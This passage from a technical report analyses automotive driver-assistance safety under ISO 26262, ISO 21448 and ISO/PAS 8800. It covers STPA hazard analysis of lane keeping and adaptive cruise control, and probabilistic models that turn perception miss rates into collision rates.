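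The five goals and the causes led to 73 requirements, of which 47 are functional safety requirements under the concept phase of ISO 26262 and 26 go beyond it. The control module alone has 34. Several requirements, such as the one for maximum sideways acceleration, have a placeholder instead of a number because the right value depends on the car.

### From a ghost line to a lane departure

Readers can trace a perception error through the whole analysis using the appendices, which NHTSA published as a separate volume. The study assigns each malfunction to a hazard separately, but the entries form a chain when arranged in the order in which the software works.

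| Step | Entry in the study |
|---|---|
| Lane detection | The system finds more lines on the left than exist, such as double or ghost markings |
| Position | It places the car closer to the edge of the lane than it is |
| Calculation | It computes a torque although the car is already on the right path |
| Command | The control module shifts the car away from the middle of the lane |
| Hazard | Too much steering makes the car leave its lane |
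| Rating | ASIL D at every level of automation |
| Safety goal | Prevent excessive steering that makes the car leave its lane |
| Requirement | Detect perception failures, including those caused by weather, lighting, ghost markings, skid marks and debris |

Whether the car leaves its lane depends on the shape of the ghost line. Suppose the software averages the left and right lines, and a ghost line runs parallel to the real left line but 1 metre inside the lane. The computed middle moves 0.5 metres to the right. A car with 0.85 metres to spare on each side drives off centre but stays in its lane. If the ghost line keeps drifting to the right, so does the computed middle, and the car follows it out of the lane.

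Most of the other requirements would not stop this chain. One requires the system to switch to a safe state if the computed torque exceeds its limit, but a wrong lane model usually produces torque within the limit. In Mountain View, the Tesla's sideways acceleration was far below the limit in UNECE's rules. Another requirement calls for a check that the torque is correct, but the torque may be correct for the lane model even when the model is wrong. Only the requirement to detect perception failures addresses the error directly, and it does not specify how the software should recognise a ghost line. It is one of the 26 that go beyond the standard's concept phase.

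The Mountain View crash shows a weakness in how the analysts assigned malfunctions to hazards. The study lists only too little steering as the result of missing a line on the left. But software that misses a worn line may use the next one instead and steer towards it, as Autosteer may have done. Counting this outcome would raise the malfunction's rating from B to D with an engaged driver. The study does cover the case elsewhere, because it links a lane that seems too wide to both too little and too much steering.

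### When nothing is broken

ISO 26262 covers risks from electrical and electronic systems that malfunction, for example because of a loose connector, a corrupted memory cell or a programming error. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards from what it calls functional insufficiencies, where either the specification falls short or the system performs less well than it needs to.

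The Ford in Philadelphia had both an ACC specification that excluded stopped vehicles at high speed and a performance insufficiency in detecting the Elantra.

An insufficiency can stay hidden for years until a triggering condition exposes it. In Mountain View, the insufficiency was that the software could mistake the paved wedge for a lane, and the triggering condition was probably a worn line beside a clearer one. Neither is dangerous alone, since the software kept the car in its lane on most roads and the worn line could have been harmless to a system that also used a map. Harm also required a barrier ahead and a driver who did not respond. Foreseeable misuse can also be a trigger under ISO 21448, but the 2019 version excluded deliberate tampering.

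Broken parts and worn lane lines also need different remedies. For a broken part, engineers add a spare, detect the fault and switch to the spare or shut the system down. Becker and colleagues consider systems with several sensors of the same type generally suitable for all levels of automation. They call for more detailed analysis of systems that mix types, such as cameras and lidar, at Levels 4 and 5, because different kinds of data are harder to compare. For a worn lane line, however, mixed sensors should be preferable. Three identical cameras will probably misread the line in the same way, so a majority vote would not correct the error, while a lidar might detect the barrier behind the line.

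ISO 21448 classifies driving scenarios as known or unknown, and as hazardous or harmless. Engineers reduce the known hazardous scenarios by improving the function or restricting its use. They look for unknown hazardous scenarios by testing, until they have enough evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard does not apply to functions with well-established and trusted test methods, such as airbags and stability control.

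### Current editions and the AI document

Becker and colleagues used the 2011 text of ISO 26262 and finished their analysis before the first document on functional insufficiencies appeared in January 2019. They acknowledge that errors in perceiving the surroundings need an analysis of their own. A new study would have more to work with:

- The second edition of ISO 26262, from December 2018, is current, including ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018), which covers the concept phase. A third edition is at the draft stage. Part 8, on supporting processes, reached the voting stage on October 14, 2026, according to ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*.
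- The first full edition of ISO 21448, from June 2022, replaced the 2019 document. A second edition was a working draft in July 2026, according to ISO.
- ISO/PAS 8800, from December 2024, extends both standards to AI. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a preliminary document that can later become a full standard, and ISO marked this one for revision in February 2026.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers wrong outputs of AI components as well as design errors and random hardware faults. It focuses on machine learning, including the kind of network that detects vehicles and lane lines, rather than on the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks. Its main practical contribution is to link each safety requirement to the training and test data behind it. For example, a requirement that a network recognise stopped cars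 at night leads to a second requirement for how many such cars the training and test images must show.

### The same method applied to ACC

The NHTSA study does not cover ACC, but its method is easy to apply to it. The following analysis is an original illustration, not a published result. It examines one command, "brake", and the loss to avoid is a collision.

The context depends on the distance to any vehicle ahead and whether the driver is already braking. There may be no vehicle in the lane ahead, one at a comfortable distance, or one so close that the car has to slow down. Of the six possible contexts, it is unsafe for the system not to brake in only one, when the vehicle ahead is too close and the driver is not braking.

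STPA distinguishes four basic ways in which a command can be unsafe, and the cases so far include examples of each.

| Type | Unsafe control action | Typical perception error | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | ACC does not brake for a stopped vehicle in the lane | Missed detection | The Fords in San Antonio and Philadelphia |
| Given wrongly | ACC brakes sharply on a free road with traffic close behind | False detection | Complaints about needless slowing in Teslas |
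| Too late | ACC starts to brake when gentle braking can no longer keep a safe gap | Distance overestimated | The injected distance errors in OpenPilot |
| Stopped too soon | ACC releases the brakes while still closing in | Target lost | A lead car that the software drops at the start of a bend |

The next step is to look for causes. The table below does this for the first row, a stopped vehicle for which ACC does not brake, by going through the software from sensor to controller.

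| Step | Why ACC does not brake | Triggering condition | Possible requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | The sensors get no usable signal from the vehicle | Glare, fog, or a truck that hides it | Limit the speed to suit the current detection distance |
| Detection | The network does not recognise a vehicle | Unusual angle, lights off | Respond to any solid object on the road at short range |
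| Fusion | Radar evidence alone does not reach the required confidence | Camera and radar disagree in the dark | Give the radar more weight when the camera's view is poor |
| Tracking | The vehicle has too little history | Cut-out | Slow down when the vehicle ahead swerves |
| Path prediction | The software places the vehicle in the next lane | Start of a bend | Combine yaw rate with lane lines and a map |
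| Target selection | A rule excludes vehicles that have never moved | Speed above the cut-off | Lift the exclusion at short range |
| Control | The software estimates that the vehicle is moving | First measurements of a new track | Assume the slowest plausible speed until the estimate settles |

None of the seven causes requires a broken part. Target selection is a gap in the specification, and the others are mainly performance insufficiencies. A fault such as a loose camera connector could have the same effect, because it would also leave the software without a usable image. STPA therefore covers the subjects of both standards in one analysis.

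A single cause is enough to prevent braking. The Philadelphia crash had at least two such causes, the missed detection and the exclusion of stopped vehicles, so removing only one would not have made ACC brake. Fixing only the most obvious cause after a crash can therefore leave the unsafe behaviour unchanged.

Several of the requirements also conflict with the second row of the first table, because a car that slows whenever the vehicle ahead swerves, or that responds to every solid object, will brake without cause more often. STPA reveals this conflict early because both unsafe actions belong to the same command. It does not show which one deserves more weight. Engineers need probabilities to decide that, for instance from fault trees that model sequences of errors.

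### Finding conditions that nobody has thought of

All these methods depend on what the analysts can imagine. The guidewords prompt them to consider a missed line, but not a specific case such as a worn line beside a clear one on a bright morning. Monkhouse, Habli and McDermid (2020), in *An Enhanced Vehicle Control Model for Assessing Highly Automated Driving Safety*, note that the 2019 version of the SOTIF standard suggested using prior knowledge and field data to identify triggering events, but analysts still had to rely on thought experiments. Identifying these events becomes harder as the car shares more of the driving with a person and exchanges data with other vehicles and the road.

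Field data helps only if engineers use it. Uber's cars often encountered people crossing outside crosswalks, but the company failed to use that data. Automated searches in simulation, such as the one Pham, Yang and Yang ran on Apollo, can also find conditions that nobody has listed, but only within what the simulator can vary.

Requirements on commands partly protect against unknown causes. For example, a rule could forbid ACC from accelerating after its target vehicle disappears unless there is evidence that the target has left the lane. This rule would work whether glare, fog or a software error hid the target. It would not have helped in San Antonio, because the Ford probably had no target vehicle ahead.

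### The driver in the risk rating

Controllability gives a manufacturer credit for the driver's ability to prevent a crash. Monkhouse and colleagues trace this idea to British guidelines from the 1990s, when electronics controlled engines and the driver was always steering and watching the road. Automation weakens the assumption that the driver can prevent a crash, because drivers who only supervise are slower to notice hazards and take over.

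The effect on the rating is large. For example, a fault that stops ACC from braking for a stopped vehicle at highway speed has severity S3. ISO 26262 allows analysts to rate exposure by how often a situation occurs, with E2 for a few times a year and E4 for almost every drive.

| How often the driver meets a stopped vehicle | Attentive driver (C1) | Inattentive driver (C3) |
|---|---|---|
| A few times a year (E2) | QM | B |
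| Almost every drive (E4) | B | D |

The same fault can therefore carry anything from no special safety requirements to the strictest ones. A driver on empty rural highways fits the upper row, and a commuter who reaches the end of a traffic queue every morning fits the lower one.

The NHTSA study rates a system both with and without an engaged driver. This is a good approach as long as manufacturers cannot simply choose the milder rating, which Becker and colleagues reserve for systems designed to ensure that the driver stays engaged. A monitoring camera alone does not justify that rating, because BlueCruise monitored its drivers' eyes and still classified both drivers as attentive just before the crashes. The manufacturer would need evidence that the camera detects inattention in time.

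Monkhouse and colleagues propose a different model of the driver. It divides driving into planning a route, choosing manoeuvres and controlling the car, and lets analysts assign parts of each to the person or the machine. It also represents what each perceives, so analysts can look for moments when the driver's and the car's perceptions of the road differ. The model could prompt an analyst to consider cases like the one in Philadelphia, where the driver may have assumed the car was monitoring the road when the car had no target. But Monkhouse and colleagues tried it on only three driver assistance systems, and they acknowledge that analysts still need a method for using it.

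### Hazards from parts with the lowest rating

A low rating can also take a component out of the safety analysis. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm argue that engineers often take a QM label to mean that a component cannot cause a hazard. In their example, a car is on a road close to a motorway, and its software wrongly places it on the motorway, where hands-off driving is allowed. The system offers hands-off driving and the driver accepts. The car then computes a wrong path, leaves its lane and hits something.

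Under ISO 26262, this unintended activation is rated S2, E2 and C2. The sum of 6 gives QM, and the analysis sets no safety goal because the driver is responsible for using the function on suitable roads. But under ISO 21448, the manufacturer still has to assess the remaining risk, however rare the situation is, because severity and controllability are both above zero.

The example is constructed, and Abbaspour and colleagues assume that the remaining risk is too high, so it shows how a hazard can escape one standard but not how often this happens. Under ISO 26262, a QM rating means only that faults in a component need no special measures, not that the component is harmless. This supports their main point that a QM rating is no reason to skip the analysis under ISO 21448. The weakness of their rule is that it selects almost every driver assistance function, since few failures of these functions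 have zero severity and are always controllable. Analysts then have to separate the serious hazards from the minor ones when they assess the remaining risk.

Abbaspour and colleagues recommend a full analysis under ISO 21448 for every AI perception component, and the use of ISO/PAS 8800 if that analysis finds hazards. They derive nine sample requirements for the software that decides whether the car is on a suitable road. One sets a minimum of 99 percent correct classifications and a maximum of one false classification in ten hours. The software has to compute its confidence at least five times a second, or 180,000 times in ten hours. If each of these counts as a classification, 99 percent accuracy would allow 1,800 errors in that time. A supplier who tested only the percentage could therefore pass with a system that offers hands-off driving on unsuitable roads many times a day.

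## From error rates to collision rates: probabilistic models of perception failure

Knowing that a system meets a target such as 99 percent correct classifications is not enough to work out how often a car will crash. Whether a missed object leads to a collision depends on how long the miss lasts, what the traffic is doing, and how well the rest of the software compensates. Several research groups have quantified these factors, and their estimates range from one collision every 25 minutes to one in about 50 years of non-stop driving. Most of that spread comes from their assumptions, not from the detectors.

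### Working backwards from a collision

In *STEAM & MoSAFE*, Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023) work back from the car's dangerous behaviour to the detector. They use their method, MoSAFE (Model-based SOTIF Analysis of Failures and Errors), to look for hazardous error sequences, which are series of errors that together cause dangerous behaviour, although each would usually be harmless alone.

In their example, a car approaches a stationary vehicle at 15 m/s (34 mph). It brakes gently at 1 m/s² and stops 15 seconds later, 5 metres short of the vehicle. The software processes ten frames a second, so the approach lasts 150 frames. The hazardous behaviour is a braking interruption, in which the software fails to detect the vehicle and the car stops braking and accelerates at 1 m/s². Once the software detects the vehicle again, the car brakes as hard as necessary, up to 8 m/s².

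The shortest interruption that can cause a collision follows from the stopping-distance formula. Suppose the interruption begins when the car has slowed to speed v and lasts for a time τ. At that point the car is v²/2 + 5 metres from the vehicle. During the interruption it covers vτ + τ²/2 metres and speeds up to v + τ, and it then needs (v + τ)²/16 metres to stop. It just touches the vehicle if

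v²/2 + 5 = vτ + τ²/2 + (v + τ)²/16.

The smallest τ that satisfies this equation is 1.97 seconds, at v = 2.5 m/s. A short interruption is therefore most dangerous near the end of the approach, about 8 metres from the vehicle. Longer interruptions can cause harder impacts.

| Total braking interruption | Highest possible impact speed | Worst injury class (ISO 26262) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1.97 s | No contact | None |
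| 1.97 to 2.29 s | 12 mph | S0 |
| 2.29 to 2.76 s | 17 mph | S1 |
| 2.76 to 3.57 s | 23 mph | S2 |
| Over 3.57 s | 34 mph | S3 |

One long interruption does more harm than several short ones with the same total length. In the example, two interruptions totaling 4 seconds led to an impact at 6 m/s, and a single interruption of only 2.39 seconds led to the same impact speed. Analysts can therefore treat several interruptions as one of the same total length to get a conservative estimate of the harm.

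### From the brakes back to the detector

The next step uses weakest preconditions, an idea from the theory of computer programs. The weakest precondition of an outcome is the broadest condition on the input that guarantees the outcome. If a program sounds an alarm whenever a temperature exceeds 100 degrees, the weakest precondition of the alarm is "above 100 degrees". "Exactly 120 degrees" also guarantees the alarm, but it leaves out most of the temperatures that trigger it. The broadest condition is useful for safety analysis because no input outside it can cause the outcome.

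Czarnecki and Kuwajima apply this to one software component at a time:

- The controller interrupts braking in exactly those frames in which the tracker reports no vehicle. An interruption of 19 frames therefore requires 19 frames without a track.
- The tracker bridges short runs of missed detections and never adds misses of its own. At least 19 missed detections must therefore have reached it.
- The detector is a neural network, and nobody can work out which images make it fail. The backward reasoning stops here, and engineers have to measure by testing how often 19 or more misses occur.

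In this example, missing fewer than 19 of the 150 frames cannot cause a collision, whether the misses come from glare, fog or an odd-looking vehicle. The limit is very cautious, because 19 or more misses do not necessarily cause a collision. A detector that missed 10 percent of frames at random would miss at least 19 in about 17 percent of approaches, although the tracker would bridge nearly all of those misses.

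Czarnecki and Kuwajima also question whether engineers need to identify every triggering condition, as the SOTIF standard calls for. They propose dividing the conditions into groups, such as types of vehicle and weather, and measuring the rate of dangerous sequences in each. Engineers then don't have to explain why a network failed, but they still need test data from every group that matters, so the method doesn't cover conditions that nobody has recorded.

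The results go into a fault tree, a diagram that breaks an unwanted event down into the combinations of errors that can cause it. In MoSAFE, each entry in the tree is a pattern of errors over time, whereas an ordinary fault tree contains single events. The example has two causes of hazardous braking, missed detections and an underestimate of the car's own speed. If both are rare and independent,

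P(hazardous braking) ≈ P(too many misses) + P(speed error too large).

The speed error is much less dangerous than the misses. The controller keeps recalculating the braking it needs from the remaining distance, so it largely corrects itself. Because the braking requirement grows with the square of speed, a car that underestimates its speed by 7 percent brakes 14 percent too gently throughout, and it overshoots its stopping point by less than 2.5 centimetres. A car that underestimates its speed by 29 percent brakes 50 percent too gently and overshoots by less than 2 metres.

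Czarnecki and Kuwajima checked the method on research software for automated driving in a detailed simulator. For that car, the model predicted that up to 16 consecutive missed frames would be safe. In 100 simulated runs for each setting, 23 missed frames caused no collisions, 24 caused collisions in 17 percent of runs, and 27 caused a collision every time. The model was too cautious mainly because it assumed the car would accelerate as hard as it could during the interruption. The 500 runs took only 7.5 hours on one desktop computer.

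The method needs components whose outputs people can interpret, so it does not work on a network that turns images directly into steering and braking. It applies to driver assistance, and Czarnecki and Kuwajima note that their braking example could be part of an ACC system. But the safety argument they build from the results leaves out the driver, so an analysis of ACC would have to add the driver's response.

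### From missed frames to collisions per hour

A limit on missed frames becomes a collision rate only with data on how often the detector exceeds it and how often the car approaches a stopped vehicle. *The missing link*, an earlier paper that Czarnecki co-wrote, supplies this calculation as part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. It calls a dangerous sequence a hazardous misperception pattern. For each pattern, the probability that a crash occurs at a given moment is

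P(crash) = P(crash | situation and pattern) × P(pattern | situation) × P(situation).

The worked case is a car at 40 km/h whose software detects vehicles with PointPillars, a neural network for lidar data. The pattern is at least 14 missed frames out of the 55 in the approach. The inputs are as follows:

- The authors set the probability that the pattern ends in a crash to 1, the worst case.
- They assume a stopped car at every intersection and an intersection every 500 metres. The car travels 1.11 metres in a tenth of a second, so the probability that a given tenth of a second ends such an approach is 1.11/500, or 0.0022.
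- They estimate the probability of the pattern from the detector's miss rate p in single frames, treating every frame as independent:

P(pattern) = Σ C(55, k) pᵏ (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 14 to 55,

where C(55, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of 55.

The result is 1 × 0.0000998 × 0.0022, or 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per tenth of a second. That is one collision with a stopped car in about 126 hours of driving if nobody intervenes. This rate is an upper bound for this type of crash.

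Most of the bound comes from a shortage of data on crowded scenes. The detector missed the car ahead in 5.2 percent of ordinary frames and 4.5 percent of crowded ones. But the test set had 1,479 ordinary frames and 67 crowded ones, so the upper confidence limit on the miss rate was 6.7 percent for ordinary scenes and 11 percent for crowded ones. Crowded scenes therefore account for 89 percent of the bound, although they make up about 4 percent of the frames and the detector did slightly better in them. If the miss rate were exactly 4.5 percent, the probability of 14 misses in a crowded scene would fall from 2 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10 million.

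The formula is also extremely sensitive to the limit. With a limit of 24 missed frames, close to what Czarnecki and Kuwajima later found in simulation, the probability for ordinary scenes drops by a factor of more than 100 million. One extra second of tolerance cannot plausibly make a car that much safer. The drop is so large because the formula makes the implausible assumption that the frames are independent.

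### The same miss rate with and without runs

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose a detector processes 20 frames per second and misses a vehicle in 10 percent of them. If the misses are independent, the probability that it misses the vehicle for a whole second is

0.1²⁰ = 10⁻²⁰.

Now suppose that the miss rate is still 10 percent, but that each miss is followed by another with probability 0.95. The first frame of the second is a miss with probability 0.1, and the other 19 follow with probability 0.95 each, which gives

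0.1 × 0.95¹⁹ = 3.8 percent.

| Probability that a miss is followed by another | Average length of a miss | Probability that a given second is entirely blind |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (independent) | 0.06 s | 10⁻²⁰ |
| 0.5 | 0.1 s | 0.00002% |
| 0.8 | 0.25 s | 0.14% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 s | 1.4% |
| 0.95 | 1 s | 3.8% |
| 0.99 | 5 s | 8.3% |

A test that counts missed frames gives all six detectors the same score. If misses were independent, a full second of consecutive misses would begin about once in 180 billion years of driving behind a vehicle, but if each miss had a 0.95 probability of being followed by another, one would begin about every 27 seconds. In simulation, a car could crash after losing the vehicle ahead for more than 0.4 seconds.

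Real misses come in runs, because whatever makes the network fail on one image usually persists into the next. *The missing link* acknowledges that misses are not independent for unusual cars, which the detector may miss in every frame. By a rough calculation, if 1 in 1,000 stopped cars were of a type the detector never recognised, those cars alone would cause a collision every 12.5 hours, ten times the rate of the published worst-case bound.

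The remedy is to measure the length of misses directly, but this requires a lot of data, because a thousand frames of the same parked car are closer to one observation than to a thousand. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) tests whether a lidar detector still meets a performance target when conditions change. The data were sufficient for a clear answer in most cases when evaluated frame by frame, but almost never when evaluated sequence by sequence.

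### Mean time between failures

Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, use a simpler approach that skips the analysis of sequences. Mean time between failures (MTBF) is the average operating time from one failure to the next, and a failure here is a collision. The rate of collisions λ is

λ = λₚ × pₛ, and MTBF = 1/λ,

where λₚ is the rate of safety-relevant perception errors and pₛ the probability that the car is in a situation where such an error causes a collision. The full model adds up this product over speed ranges, types of road, and both missed and false detections.

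To estimate pₛ, Oboril and colleagues used highD, which contains 150 hours of drone recordings from German highways. They counted a situation as dangerous if the vehicle ahead was braking, or if the time to collision was below 5 seconds when allowing for possible acceleration by the following car. Weighted by speed, situations were dangerous 19.9 percent of the time. The researchers left out false detections because, in this traffic, unnecessary hard braking had to last more than a second to cause a serious collision.

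The formula can also give the miss rate allowed by a target MTBF. German highways have one crash with serious or fatal injuries per 130,000 hours of driving. To reach an MTBF of 1 million hours, about eight times better, a car could have at most 5 × 10⁻⁶ severe misses per hour, or one in 200,000 hours.

In the other direction, Oboril and colleagues ran PointPillars on 1.4 hours of public recordings and found three severe misses covering 17 frames, or 12.1 missed frames per hour. At 0.199 collisions per missed frame, this gives a collision about every 25 minutes.

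That figure illustrates the method and is not a forecast for a real car. The detector was an academic one used on its own, and the recordings were not made on highways. Oboril and colleagues also assumed that every missed vehicle was standing still, but took the share of dangerous situations from ordinary moving traffic.

They also counted each missed frame as a new error, as they point out. Counting the three misses as three events instead gives one collision in 2.3 hours. Even that number is very uncertain, because three events are compatible with anything from about 0.8 to 11 hours. The misses lasted 1.1 seconds on average, which would have been too short to cause a collision in Czarnecki and Kuwajima's example.

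The formula also treats perception errors and dangerous situations as independent. Across all highway driving, this cannot distort the result by more than a factor of five, because cars are in a "dangerous" situation a fifth of the time. The distortion can be far larger for rare situations. Stopped vehicles on a highway at night are rare and unusually hard to detect, so an average miss rate is a poor estimate of how often the system misses them.

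### Why the results differ so much

Popov, Buerkle and colleagues (2022, *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures*) model the car as moving at random between states such as normal driving, a correctly perceived hazard, an overlooked hazard and an accident. From the highD dataset, they estimated that a hazard begins about every 18 seconds. In this model, the probability of an accident within 9,100 hours of driving is almost 2 percent if the software overlooks 1 hazard in 10,000, and 8 percent if it overlooks 5 in 10,000.

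For the first figure, the car meets about 1.8 million hazards in 9,100 hours and overlooks 180 of them. Popov and colleagues assume that roughly 1 in 10,000 overlooked hazards ends in an accident, which gives 180 × 0.00011, or 2 percent. They had no data for this accident probability, which affects the result as much as the miss rate does.

| | What counts as an error | Probability that it ends in a collision | Average time between collisions |
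|---|---|---|---|
| Oboril and colleagues | A frame with a severe miss, 12 per hour | 20% | 25 minutes |
| *The missing link* | 14 missed frames in one approach, 1 in 10,000 approaches | 100% | 126 hours |
| Popov and colleagues | An overlooked hazard, 1 in 10,000 hazards | About 0.01% | About 460,000 hours |

All three used PointPillars for at least part of their data. The driving conditions differ, but the largest difference is in the third column. A single collision probability for all misses will be wrong in most cases, because a brief miss with plenty of room rarely ends in a collision, while a long one close to a stopped vehicle almost always does.

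Popov and colleagues also found that making the misses several times longer had no visible effect on safety. This is not evidence that long misses are harmless, because their model gave an overlooked hazard the same probability of an accident however long the miss lasted. Their more useful finding is that if the software mishandled only 1 in a million of the hazards it perceives correctly, the probability of an accident in 9,100 hours would exceed 80 percent, because there are so many such hazards.

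### Sensors that fail together

Engineers often rely on redundancy to reach very low failure rates. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues for independent sensing subsystems, each able to support safe driving without the other. If each subsystem fails once in 10,000 approaches and the failures are independent, both fail on the same approach once in 100 million. This multiplication is valid only if the failures have no common cause.

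Fog is such a cause for cameras and lidar. In an illustrative case, 2 percent of approaches to a stopped vehicle happen in thick fog. Each sensor misses the vehicle in 40 percent of those approaches and 0.2 percent of the others, or about 1 percent overall.

| | Actual probability that all miss | Probability if the sensors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 1% |
| Two sensors | 0.32% | 0.01% |
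| Three sensors | 0.13% | 0.0001% |

The second sensor cuts the misses by a factor of three, whereas the independence formula predicts a factor of 100. Nearly all the remaining misses happen in fog, so improving either sensor in clear weather would prevent almost none of them. Adding a radar would help much more than adding a third sensor that also performs poorly in fog, because fog hardly affects radio waves.

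Two sensors with different weaknesses can regularly fail together in one kind of situation, even without a common physical cause. In Philadelphia, the Elantra was poorly lit, which is hard for a camera, and stationary, which is hard for radar software.

Software can also cause correlated errors. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes frozen frames and delays that corrupt data before fusion, and calibration faults that shift positions while each sensor appears to work normally. Similar training can have the same effect. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) found correlated errors in neural networks that did the same task, even when they worked with different data. The experiments used simple images and the results do not transfer directly to cameras, lidar and radar, but they are a good reason to measure whether errors are independent before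 relying on it.

A fault tree shows where correlation between errors matters. If either of two errors is enough to cause a hazard, the sum of their probabilities is an upper limit on the hazard's probability, even when the errors share a cause. If the hazard requires both errors, as with redundant sensors, multiplying their probabilities can greatly underestimate the risk when they share a cause. Czarnecki and Kuwajima therefore require analysts to model simultaneous failures of redundant parts explicitly. A practical way to do this is to calculate the risk separately for fog, darkness and clear weather, weight each result by how often that condition occurs, and add them.

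### How many missed objects matter

Kaul and colleagues' braking-demand metric scores each missed object by the hardest braking it would have required. The metric measures each miss in the traffic in which it occurred, so it avoids one of these assumptions, that misses and dangerous situations are independent. Most misses turn out never to require hard braking.

The most severe category, "imminent", covers demands above 6 m/s². Each detector produced several hundred such misses, but Kaul and colleagues treat these counts as upper bounds because their filter ignores lanes and so includes oncoming cars on the other side of the road.

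A stricter filter, which predicts one path for each vehicle and checks whether the two overlap, reduced the number of misses with a demand above 4 m/s² from 2,946 to 47. This filter can overlook collisions that result from a later manoeuvre, so the true number probably lies between the two. A range this wide is useful for choosing recordings to examine, but far too uncertain for calculating a collision rate.

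A detection more than 2 metres from the true position counts as a miss, although a car might cope with it well. Even a real miss that demands extreme braking can be easy to avoid by steering. In one case, a missed car in the same lane would have required braking at 10 m/s², the top of the scale, but steering around it would have taken only 0.5 m/s² of sideways acceleration. ACC and most AEB systems do not steer around obstacles, so the braking figure is the relevant one for them.

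### The data these models lack

Validating a collision rate directly takes a lot of driving. If a system averages B hours between collisions, the probability of driving T hours without one is e^(−T/B). For 95 percent confidence that the true average is at least B, a fleet has to drive about 3B hours without a collision. Showing that a system matches the human rate of one serious crash in 130,000 hours would therefore require about 390,000 hours without a serious crash, and a major software update could make that evidence obsolete.

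The same arithmetic applies to false braking once there is an acceptable limit. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) shows how to derive one for AEB by dividing the distance all vehicles travel in a year by the number of rear-end collisions, which gives the average distance between collisions. A limit of one false braking event per that distance is conservative, because not every false stop leads to a collision.

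A carmaker can cover the distance quickly, since a fleet of 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day accumulates 390,000 hours in four days. The main obstacle is that a car that misses a vehicle usually has no record of the miss. Somebody has to establish afterwards what was on the road, either by labelling recordings by hand or by comparing them with data from a better sensor. Carmakers do this for selected recordings but rarely publish the results.

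Researchers therefore combine whatever public data they can find, even when the sources do not match. *The missing link* used recordings from a German city on clear summer days. Oboril and colleagues combined German highway traffic with a detector tested elsewhere because they found no public highway dataset large enough. Even highD was too small for their purpose, since the distribution of speeds kept changing noticeably as they added recordings. The drivers in highD are also human, and they may get into dangerous situations more or less often than an automated car would.

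Crash records like the two seconds of data from the Ford in Philadelphia cannot show how often such misses occur without a crash.

Popov and colleagues suggest that carmakers' fleet data could supply some of the missing parameters. The distance at which the software first detects each stopped vehicle would be particularly useful. Cars could record it whenever the software first detects a vehicle at close range on a road where the sensors should have picked it up much earlier. Such late detections are far more common than crashes, so predicting their frequency in rain, in fog and at night would be a meaningful test of a model. These records would still omit vehicles that the software never detects. To find those, engineers would have to search recordings of drives in which the driver suddenly braked or swerved while the software reported a clear road.
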